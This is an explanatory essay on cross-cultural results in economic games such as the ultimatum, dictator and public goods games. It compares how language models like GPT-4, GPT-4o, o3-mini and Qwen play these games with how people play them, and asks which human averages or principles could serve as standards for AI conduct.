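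*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) examines whether play still varies between societies when all the players are students, rather than a mix of students, herders and hunters. The study tested 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social class in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and the usual payoffs. In one version, players could also punish one another after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, who never learned who had imposed it.

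Some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, and how common it was largely determined whether the chance to punish helped a group cooperate.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 tokens | 18.0 tokens |
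| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

How cities rank by contribution also depends on the rules. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when players couldn't punish each other, but little more than half as much when they could. A single game therefore can't show which society is more cooperative, let alone whether an AI is more cooperative than people in general.

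Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment, since people who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round. Others may have disliked looking bad by comparison, or wanted everyone to behave alike. Herrmann and colleagues found less antisocial punishment where the public strongly condemns tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is strong. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels to democracy, but China is an exception, because students in Chengdu punished high contributors relatively little. Students at one university are also weak evidence about a whole country.

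Antisocial punishment, in which players punish someone who contributed more than they did, is the clearest example of human conduct that an AI should not copy, however common it is locally. The person punished has already earned less than the punishers that round, and every moral ideal considered earlier counts against hurting someone worse off. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* points out that the punishers also gain from the generosity they punish. Students in different cities differed much less in how they punished people who contributed less than they did, so they seem to agree more about free riders.

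### Which people AI models resemble

AI models learn from text, and some societies have produced far more of it than others. For *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave an OpenAI GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as trust, religion and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and calculated how closely the model's answers followed people's average answers in each of 65 nations, using responses from 94,278 people in total.

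The resemblance was strongest for the United States and culturally similar countries, and weakest for countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, resemblance had a correlation of −0.70 with cultural distance from the United States, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The model also sorted words in a Western way. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. The model tended to pair words by category, as people in the Netherlands and Finland do.

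The correlation is based on opinions and word puzzles, not decisions about money, so it doesn't show that the model would divide $10 like an American. Models' answers to questionnaires have also predicted their choices poorly.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave the same survey to five models. All of them leaned toward WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5 leaned the most, and BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages, leaned the least. Both studies show that training can produce such a lean and that its strength varies, but the models they tested are several generations old, so the results don't show how strong the lean is in current models.

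Zhou and colleagues also asked whether a less Western model would be better. They used three language models to check each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, gave answers that conflicted with the declaration 14.0% and 15.6% of the time, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4. BLOOM, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. From these rates, they claim that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights.

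The link is weaker than that comparison suggests. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, had a rate of 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's. It too agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. When Zhou and colleagues used the human rights declaration of the Southeast Asian countries instead, GPT-3.5 did worse than both BLOOM and Qwen. Some of the answers counted as violations weren't opinions. One was that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, which describes an abuse without approving of it.

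The study does establish that representing more people and respecting everyone's rights are separate goals. A model could endorse a husband's control over his wife because it perfectly matched the survey answers of some country.

Researchers can also tell a model which society to imitate. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built profiles of six small-scale societies from web searches and instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member of each. These "synthetic cultural agents" played the dictator and ultimatum games, answering each question 100 times. The agents modeled on the Machiguenga and the Tsimane were more self-interested than those modeled on the Aché, as in the human experiments, and none was purely selfish.

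The resemblance is only qualitative. Ranking societies roughly correctly is much easier than predicting that one group offers 26% and another 48%. The web pages used to create a profile may also describe the original experiments, so the agent could be repeating a known result. And 100 answers based on one profile vary because of randomness in the model, not because of differences among 100 people.

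González Bonorino and colleagues recommend using their agents to plan fieldwork, not to replace it. They also produced results for the Yanomami of the Amazon, who had never played these games. The Yanomami agent kept a large share as dictator but often refused low offers. This result is a prediction that still needs testing, and a developer who used it as the Yanomami baseline would be comparing one model with another instead of with people.

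### A world average

One response to this variation is to average across all the societies studied. For the ultimatum game, this gives nearly the same result as the mostly student samples, whose pooled average offer is 40%. In the 2005 study, the simple average of the 15 societies' mean offers is 39%, and counting every pair equally gives 40%.

A model that offers 40% would therefore seem typically human by either measure, yet it would offer 14 percentage points more than the Machiguenga and 17 points less than the people of Lamalera. The averages agree because differences between societies cancel out, and there is no reason to expect this in other games. Henrich and colleagues note that play varies even within rich countries, where adults who aren't students give 40% to 50% in the dictator game and students usually average 20% to 30%.

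An average across societies also depends on whether each society or each person counts equally, and neither choice follows from the data. If each society counts equally, a few hundred Hadza foragers affect the average as much as a nation of a billion people, but if each person does, the small societies whose play revealed the variation have almost no effect on the average.

The average of several customs may not itself be a custom. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and driving in the middle would be dangerous. An average offer of 40% isn't dangerous, but it has no special standing for someone whose neighbors offer half or a quarter.

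Using a world average as the minimum for AI avoids basing the standard on the least generous group, but the average still depends heavily on who is included. A minimum based on the least generous of the 15 societies would allow an offer of 25%, while one based on the most generous would require 57%, more than an equal share.

### A local average for each user

An AI could instead follow the average of each user's own society. This is clearly right for an AI used as a human surrogate, since a researcher who wants to predict how the Hadza will respond to low offers needs data from the Hadza, preferably the whole distribution. Following local averages also fits the argument from predictability, because people mostly rely on the customs around them.

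Using average human play as a target for AI conduct raises the question of what counts as a society. In the 2005 study, Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% and those in the smaller camps offered 27%, although people move freely between camps. In Chile, the Mapuche contributed about a third of their money in a public goods game and their non-Mapuche neighbors contributed 58%, although the two groups had lived side by side and intermarried for at least a century. Each of these two samples had only 12 people, but the example shows that "Chilean" could be an unhelpful category.

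Most of the variation is between individuals in the same group. Group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers in Henrich and colleagues' data. For the smallest offer people would accept, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues found that it accounted for about 34%. An AI that based its offer on the user's nationality would be applying a stereotype, usually an inaccurate one. Asking the user would be more respectful and more informative.

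Local averages could also make an AI exploit people who put up with bad treatment. In the 2006 study, given how often people rejected each offer, the offer that would have earned a proposer the most was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two. An AI that learned only what each population accepts, and tried to keep as much as possible, would offer some people five times as much as others only because they reject low offers more often.

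### No average at all

The remaining option is to stop using averages as a target and judge an AI by principles, while still letting it learn local customs. It needs to know these customs because, for example, an AI that gave an Au villager 80% of a sum, believing that more is always kinder, might impose an unwelcome debt. It should learn what a large gift means to the Au, which it could not learn from their average offer of 43%.

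A critic may object that the principles would come from the same rich countries as the averages. Developers in California may think an equal split is neutral because they are used to it. The objection is fair, and calling a principle universal doesn't answer it, but evidence that different societies accept the principle helps more. An equal split was the most common offer, or one of the two most common, in eight of the 15 societies in the 2005 study. Zhou and colleagues found the African, Arab and Southeast Asian human rights charters broadly in line with the Universal Declaration on dignity and equality, despite differences such as the African charter's emphasis on collective rights.

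Such agreement is limited, because governments sign the charters and their citizens may disagree with them. The charters also contain no rule for dividing $10. Rights can rule out some conduct, such as paying women less than men for the same work, but they leave many acceptable choices. Within those limits, an AI can follow local custom, as it could where the moral ideals conflict, without anyone having to calculate an average.

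### When the two parties come from different societies

A local average can't serve as a standard when the people involved have different customs. For example, the Quichua and the Achuar live together in one part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. Henrich and colleagues report that the researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. Achuar proposers still offered 43% on average, and Quichua proposers 25%.

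Suppose an AI replaces the proposers and has $100 to divide each time. If it follows the proposer's custom, the same responder gets $43 when the AI replaces an Achuar and $25 when it replaces a Quichua. If it follows the responder's custom, it offers $43 to every Achuar and $25 to every Quichua, which is discrimination by any ordinary definition. If it offers the average, $34, it follows neither custom.

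An equal split avoids these problems when neither side has a stronger claim to the money. It treats both groups alike, and in every population Henrich, McElreath and colleagues tested, people were less likely to reject half than any smaller offer. People may accept an offer they don't think is fair, but one that few people anywhere refuse is a sensible starting point for strangers who share no custom.

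Outside the laboratory, one side often has a stronger claim because it did more of the work or took more of the risk. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a claim, and an AI can't settle that disagreement by looking at averages. It can explain the proposed split to both of them, ask whether they see the situation differently and let them change it. If someone might take a gift as a debt, the AI can also say that nothing is expected in return, though people may not believe this from a machine.

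## How AI models score against human players

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 88,595 people who had played the same economic games on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The people came from more than 50 countries, and most were college or high school students. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so their scores don't describe current ones, but later researchers have reused the human data and the scoring rule.

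The researchers couldn't pay the models, so they asked each one how it would play, 30 times per role in separate sessions. Most of the human data consist of one choice per person. The spread of a model's choices therefore shows how much one model varies when asked the same question again, rather than how individuals differ from one another, as the spread of human choices does.

### A test that rewards the most common choice

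In Alan Turing's test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person. Mei and colleagues replaced the judge with a calculation. They drew one choice at random from the model's sessions and one from the human players, and checked which was more common among people. The more common choice won, and equally common choices tied.

Suppose half of all dictators give 50% of the money, 40% give nothing and 10% give 30%, for an average gift of 28%. Three players would then score as follows against a randomly chosen person.

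| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Another random person | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Always gives 28% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A model that always makes the most common human choice never loses, because no human choice is more common. A model that always gives the human mean loses every time in this example, because nobody gives exactly 28%. A model that reproduced the whole human distribution would score the same as the random person, which is worse than the model that always gives half.

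This makes the rule a poor test of whether a model can stand in for people, and it is also a poor test of good conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55% of the human choices were defections, so no model could score higher than one that always defected.

Mei and colleagues mention in a footnote that a judge who also knew the model's habits could reach the opposite verdict. Seeing a gift of 50%, this judge would reason that the model always gives that much while people do so only half the time, and so would pick the model every time.

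On average across the games, GPT-4 won 45% of its comparisons and lost 31%, so by this rule it seemed more human than a random person, who wins and loses equally often. GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%. GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where it usually cooperated, and as the sender in the trust game, where it generally sent half, while people tend to send much more or much less.

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same rule to five families of chatbots, with 50 answers from each model in each game. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the highest winning rate, at 46%. The paper also compared distributions of choices using the Wasserstein distance, and no chatbot came close to the human distribution. The nearest was an old version of GPT-3.5, the model that had lost more often than it won in the earlier study. Its choices were relatively varied, which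 hurts a model under the scoring rule but helps it when researchers compare distributions.

### Half every time

Both versions of ChatGPT were more generous than people on average as the dictator and as the proposer in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave or offered exactly half of the money in every session in these two roles. Both models also returned more in the trust game and contributed more to the public good. Neither ever kept everything as a dictator, returned nothing or contributed nothing, though a substantial share of people did. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 45% of the time, and the two models cooperated in 77% and 92% of their sessions.

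Mei and colleagues then looked for the goal that would best explain these choices. For the chatbots, it was to maximize an equally weighted average of the player's own payoff and the partner's. But a dictator with this goal, like a utilitarian dictator, would find every gift equally good and so have no reason to give exactly half.

A second version of the formula, which Xie and colleagues also used, gives such a reason by making each extra dollar worth less than the last:

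*U* = (*b* × √(own payoff) + (1 − *b*) × √(partner's payoff))².

The best gift in the dictator game is then (1 − *b*)² / (*b*² + (1 − *b*)²) of the sum, where *b* is the weight on one's own payoff. Chatbots' choices across the games fitted best with *b* at 0.5, which makes the best gift 50%. Human choices fitted best with a slightly higher *b* of 0.6, which makes it 31%, near the 28% that people give on average. A single *b* doesn't describe individual people, whose choices clustered around several values and were harder to predict than the chatbots'.

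The chatbots also didn't all follow the same standard of fairness. As receivers in the trust game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to return $100 out of $150 when the sender had put in $50. That repays the investment and splits the profit, so both players gain $50, but the sender ends with $150 and the receiver with $50. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money equally in the dictator game, yet in the ultimatum game it often offered the other player $90 or more out of $100. Neither fairness nor caution seems to explain such high offers.

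### GPT-4o and the weight on guilt

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with 112 people. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees what the first has done. Players in the trust and ultimatum games choose between two options, such as an equal or an unequal offer. Each game had six sets of payoffs. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had optimized for mathematics, science and coding.

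| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Cooperate after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Cooperate after the other defects | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Share the gains | 33% | 95% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game: offer half | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Accept an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 100% |

The researchers used choices like these to estimate how much weight GPT-4o puts on guilt, envy and universalization. Chen and colleagues give its guilt weight as 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy weight as 0.18, compared with 0.16. Its weight on universalization was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while people's was 0.10. The February 2026 version of the paper by Lu and colleagues gives GPT-4o weights of 0.61 for guilt, 0.04 for envy and 0.05 for universalization, the last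 of which was statistically significant. The envy estimate is evidently unstable, but GPT-4o's guilt weight is at least two and a half times the human one in both sets of figures.

Fehr and Schmidt's linear model predicts that a player in the dictator game will give half if their guilt weight is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Both estimates of GPT-4o's weight are above 0.5, so the model predicts that it will give $5 out of $10, as most chatbots did in Xie and colleagues' tests. The model predicts that a player with the human weight of 0.24 will give nothing, but people give $2.80 on average.

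Adding universalization doesn't fix the prediction. If a player is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, the guilt weight needed for giving falls to (1 − κ)/2, where κ is the weight on universalization. With the human κ of 0.10, the required guilt weight is 0.45, still far above 0.24.

The prediction fails because the estimate treats 112 people as a single player. The resulting weight falls between those of generous and selfish people and describes neither group. The estimation allows for random departures from the best choice, which would produce some gifts, but those gifts would count as mistakes, and small gifts would be more common than equal splits.

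Anyone who wants a model to behave like the average person should be careful about which average they use. If a developer trained GPT-4o until its guilt weight matched the human average of 0.24, the model would keep everything in the dictator game.

Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible, though they don't claim to have found its real motives. Its choices barely changed when the payoffs did, whereas people cooperated more when cooperating paid more. The payoffs they used can't fully separate this rule from strong guilt. Leaving universalization aside, a second mover never needs a guilt weight above 0.56 to match the first player's cooperation in the twelve prisoner's dilemmas and trust games. A player with a weight of 0.61 would therefore match it in all of them, as would a player following the fixed rule.

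A harsher game would show whether GPT-4o acts out of guilt or follows the rule. If defecting gave the second mover 90 points and the first mover 10, while cooperating gave them 30 each, only a guilt weight above 0.75 would justify cooperating. GPT-4o should then defect if it acts out of guilt and cooperate if it follows the rule.

GPT-4o's answers in the ultimatum game fit the weights less well. When the proposer offered 15 points out of 100, GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, compared with 81% for people. A player with little envy should accept such an offer more often than people do.

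### Opening moves and later rounds

Most of these comparisons cover single decisions. Bin Tareaf tested whether models also resemble people as a game goes on by running twelve models through SILICA, in groups and pairs that played repeatedly. All twelve had downloadable weights and were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models behave.

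In the first round of the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with complete data had average contributions close enough to the human average of 50% to pass the test. By the tenth round, none of them matched the human average.

| Players | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% |
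| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only Qwen3 32B contributed less. Even a simple program that bases its contribution on what others contribute reproduced the human pattern of decline, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

Even the agreement in the first round may mean little. Half is an obvious amount to contribute, and the average did not change between runs for three of the eight models that passed, whereas people's contributions vary widely.

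In the other games, the models rarely matched human play. One model of twelve matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, and none matched the average human gift in the dictator game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model fell outside the human range of 20% to 50% cooperation. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two hardly ever cooperated.

These results are failures for a researcher who needs models to stand in for people, but in much of this play the models treat other players better than people do. Four Gemma 2 players who contribute 99% earn about 32 points each in the last round, compared with 21.8 for people. Gemma 2 easily passes this game if the human average is only a minimum.

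When players could pay to punish each other, however, final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points. Among people, the chance to punish usually raises contributions, though not everywhere. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

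### Reordering and rewording

A preference for cooperation shouldn't depend on which option is listed first. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma without changing the wording or payoffs, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's fell by 40.

Qwen3 14B cooperated in 85% of rounds before the swap in the order of the actions and in about 27% afterward, which is within the human range. A researcher who tested only one order could therefore have reported that the model was either humanlike or unusually cooperative, depending on the order used.

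Such large effects from presentation alone were uncommon. Bin Tareaf separated changes in the format of the instructions from changes in their content. Format changes, such as turning a description into a table, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Content changes, such as telling a model that it is self-interested, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. A player can reasonably respond to new content, and people do so too. But one of the content changes was an instruction to reason step by step before answering, which many researchers would regard as neutral, and it cut cooperation by Qwen3 8B from 100% to about 1%.

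Larger commercial models are also sensitive to wording. The GPT-4o results in the table above come from instructions that Lu and colleagues had adapted for machines. With the original human instructions, GPT-4o's average rates of investing, sharing and cooperating with a cooperator changed by no more than three percentage points, but its rate of cooperating with a player who had just defected rose from 2% to 95%. The human rate was 6%.

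Lu and colleagues describe their results as robust to the wording, which is true for most of the choices. But two versions of the same instructions would give opposite answers about whether GPT-4o responds to defection as people do. The difference matters because a model that cooperates with everybody is easy to exploit, unlike one that stops when the other player defects. Following the usual advice to give people and models identical text would mean using the 95% result, the less human of the two.

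Some effects of context resemble human ones. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT became significantly more generous when they asked it to explain its choice or told it that a third party would be watching, much as people in the dictator game give more when the experimenter can see them. ChatGPT also played differently after it had been in the other player's position. The model could have learned these patterns from text about people who care about their reputation, so the results don't show that it cares about its own.

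### Testing for memorized results

Textbooks and research papers describe all the classic games and how people played them. A model that rejects low offers in the ultimatum game may therefore be repeating its training data. To test this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the famous result was no longer the profitable one.

In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing, so one who wants the most points should refuse anything below 40 out of 100. In the ordinary game, people often refuse offers below about a third. Under either pattern, a responder rejects 20 and accepts 50. Offers of 33 and 37 distinguish the two, because a responder who repeats the human pattern accepts them, while one who works from the new payoffs rejects them.

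At first, the responders received offers from another copy of the same model, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in the revealing range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 in both versions of the game.

In the altered game, where a model got 40 points for rejecting an offer, only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting at the right offer. R1-Distill, the only one with special training in reasoning, rejected offers of up to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3 32B looked most like a model repeating a memorized result. It had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points in the altered game.

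An overall rejection rate would hide these differences. A model that rejects every offer appears to respond to the new payoffs, because most rejections are now profitable. Two of the models rejected nearly every offer even in the ordinary game, where rejection never pays.

Qwen3 32B also showed signs of recitation in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned a player more than defecting, which removed any reason to defect in the last round. The model cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds, as players in the ordinary game often do.

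Asking a model whether it recognizes a game can't replace such tests, because recognition didn't predict how the models played. Play that looks like memory of a known experiment can also come partly from the order in which options are listed. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list of ten, trying to match the other. When all the agents saw the list in the same order, the five models with complete records agreed from the first meeting, always on the first name. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these models still settled on the same name, but needed between 75 and 129 meetings, up from 50. The models shared a preference for that name, but the list order explained much of their early agreement.

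### Strategic reasoning

Models and people can differ in skill as well as generosity. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied skill in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, using rock-paper-scissors, where one player's win is the other's loss, so generosity hardly matters. The players were 411 people and four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Their opponents were 15 simple programs, and each game lasted 300 rounds.

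A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses moves at random can't be exploited but earns only about 0.67 points per round. Every program had a weakness that an attentive player could exploit. One kind, for instance, spent 90% of its rounds playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous move. A player who noticed this could earn at least 2.6 points per round.

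The strongest models won more often than people did and beat more complicated opponents. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs. They used it to find easy-to-read programs that predicted each player's next move well. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned which moves had worked well and tracked the opponent. The program for Gemini tracked the opponent in more detail and also took into account what other moves would have earned. Wang and colleagues, all of whom worked for Google during the study, caution that a program can predict choices well without showing what caused them.

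Using human play as a standard is complicated even where the model's values are not in question. People offer 40% in the ultimatum game partly because they don't know what the responder will refuse. A model that cared about the responder exactly as much as people do, but could predict refusals better, would need less caution and might offer less. Because the human average results partly from uncertainty, it gives little protection against a player who is less uncertain.

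Models differ from people in more than the quality of their strategy, though Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, comes close to attributing the whole difference to strategy. Teo describes human play as a game's textbook solution plus a correction for people's inability to do all the necessary calculations. The textbook solutions are in the models' training data, so in familiar games models should produce them without the correction.

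The theory fits o3-mini, which played almost exactly as a purely self-interested player would. It doesn't fit GPT-4, which gave half in the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing. It also doesn't easily explain the results in Teo's survey of fifteen studies, which finds models fairer or more cooperative than people in some games and closer to the self-interested solution in others. The survey also lists a study in which models coordinated worse than people. Models' training data includes the results of experiments as well as the textbook solutions, and the threshold of 30 that Qwen3 32B adopted was roughly what people use and came from neither the payoffs nor the textbook.

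### The typical and the ideal

As a dictator, GPT-4 always gave away half of the money. People consider that gift the most appropriate, but it isn't what they give on average. If this pattern is general, a model's answer to a question about people may mix what they do with what they approve of.

GPT-4o's forecasts provide a partial test, because Lu and colleagues asked it both how it would play and how often other participants would cooperate.

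| Choice | People's actual rate | GPT-4o's forecast | GPT-4o's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 30% | 53% | 97% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 67% | 98% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 59% | 97% |
| Share the gains | 33% | 64% | 95% |
| Accept an unequal offer | 91% | 63% | 92% |

In the first four rows, the forecast lies between what people did and what GPT-4o did itself. If each forecast is a weighted average of the actual human rate and full cooperation, then full cooperation has a weight of 27% to 52%, depending on the choice. People's own forecasts were much closer to the actual rates. For example, they expected 33% of others to cooperate first.

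Uncertainty could explain some of this, since a forecaster who doesn't know the answer tends to guess near 50%. That seems to be what happened with unequal offers, where GPT-4o's forecast was too low. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the other four forecasts were too favorable to people, putting rates above 50% that were actually below it.

An economist who has to use such a model as a surrogate for human players would get more accurate results by asking it what other people will do than by having it play. For the first move in the prisoner's dilemma, asking for a prediction reduces the error from 67 percentage points to 23, which is still large.

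Training with human feedback is a likely cause, since Shapira and colleagues found that it made models worse at predicting play in repeated games. Instructions don't reliably remove the effect. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates, but in Bin Tareaf's tests, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B.

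A model's lean toward the ideal is a problem when users can't tell whether an answer describes what people do or what people approve of. For example, someone who asks a model what share people usually offer in a negotiation may offer more than they need to if the answer is partly an ideal.

### Newer models

Not every model leans this way. In tests by Lu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) nearly always cooperated, while the same company's o3-mini (January 2025 version) almost never did. Chen and colleagues write that other leading models are "nice but naïve", like GPT-4o, but o3-mini and its successor, o4-mini, were neither. These two models would fail a standard requiring an AI to treat others at least as well as people do.

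Differences between generations can be just as large in open models. Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5 7B, a later model of the same size, cooperated in all of them. Larger models also do not always play more like people. Qwen3 32B came closer than any other model to the human distribution in the 11–20 game, and much closer than the smaller Qwen3 models. But it began the public goods game by contributing 15%, while people and Qwen3 14B contributed half.

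Among recent results, Polachek and colleagues' comparison with Indian villagers is the most direct evidence on generosity, and their ten models did not all differ from people in the same direction. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models in Wang and colleagues' study, played a game with nothing to share. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations, and we can't infer from earlier models whether these give half, like GPT-4, or keep everything, like the self-interested player in economics textbooks. Bin Tareaf has published SILICA's code and transcripts, so other researchers can put the same questions to new models.

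## What people expect of machines in the same games

A model that gives half of the money in the dictator game gives more than people do on average, but people may want a machine to be more generous than they are. Expecting something of an AI can mean predicting it or demanding it, and someone who predicts a stingy offer from a machine can still resent it. Ratings of what is appropriate measure demands, but the way people play against machines also depends on their predictions and on how much they care about whoever gets the money.

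### Rating the same gift from a person and from an AI

Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people to rate choices in two games. For the dictator game, 1,153 British participants rated all eleven ways to split £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person made the decision, and half read that a person had delegated it to a large language model.

The researchers used Krupka and Weber's method, paying participants a 50p bonus if their rating of one randomly chosen split matched the most common rating. They scored the four ratings, from very inappropriate to very appropriate, as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. In the instructions, they defined appropriate behavior as what most people agree is correct or ethical, but they also asked participants for their own opinions, so some ratings may mix the two.

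The averages below come from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Gift out of £10 | Rating if a person gives it | Rating if an AI gives it |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Both groups rated giving half as the most appropriate, although Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that the most appropriate gift would be larger for an AI. Participants rated eight of the eleven gifts, those from £0 to £7, as significantly less appropriate when they came from an AI. The largest differences were about 0.2 points on a scale where neighboring answers are two thirds of a point apart. A difference of that size would result if three in ten participants lowered their answer by one step.

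Some participants probably disliked having an AI make the decision at all, since the equal split lost almost as much approval as the £4 gift. It should not have lost approval if they had only wanted more generosity from an AI. Some participants did want more generosity. Ratings fell more for gifts below half than for gifts above half, and nearly twice as many participants considered giving away everything the best choice for an AI as for a person.

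Participants read that the AI would receive the £10 and keep whatever it didn't give away, while the person who had delegated the decision got nothing from the split. Ratings might differ for an AI that keeps the money for its user.

### Rejecting offers

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. In one version both players were people, in another an AI responded on someone's behalf, and in the third an AI made the offer.

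Niszczota and Antoniou expected participants to disapprove when an AI rejected a person's offer, since people tend to see machines as tools rather than as enforcers of fairness. They found no significant difference between how participants rated an AI's rejection and a person's, though this doesn't prove that people judge the two alike. For offers of $2 or less, participants rated the AI about 0.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance given how many offers the researchers tested.

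Participants also didn't find it more appropriate to reject a low offer when it came from an AI, but they were more tolerant of rejecting a generous one. Rejecting $8 scored −0.56 when a person offered it and −0.41 when an AI did. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want an AI to be too generous with its user's money. But a rejection would cost that user the remaining $2, so it wouldn't protect their money. Participants may instead have thought that such a generous offer was a mistake.

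Experiments on actual rejections disagree. Alan Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people reacted less strongly to low offers from a computer than to low offers from a person, but Borthakur and colleagues found in 2025 that people rejected low offers from an AI more often. Computers in 2003 could hardly have intended anything by an offer, whereas people may now see a low offer from an AI as an attempt to exploit them, perhaps by a user who wants to avoid blame.

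### How people treat ChatGPT as a partner

People often cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) measured this penalty in five games with 2,905 participants in Britain, in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one player in a pair, but that player still received the money. The researchers had collected its choices in advance from a version released in January 2023.

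In the stag hunt, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, so defecting makes sense only for a player who doubts that the other will cooperate. In the coordination game, both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. Some participants always knew whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, and they made a separate choice for each case.

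| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: send money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: pick the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

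Mistrust explains part of the penalty, and it was only sometimes justified. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so participants who defected against it earned 3 points less than they would have by cooperating. But it often returned little in the trust game, so senders had reason to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT also always cooperated, participants might have defected because they mistrusted it or because they wanted to take advantage of its cooperation.

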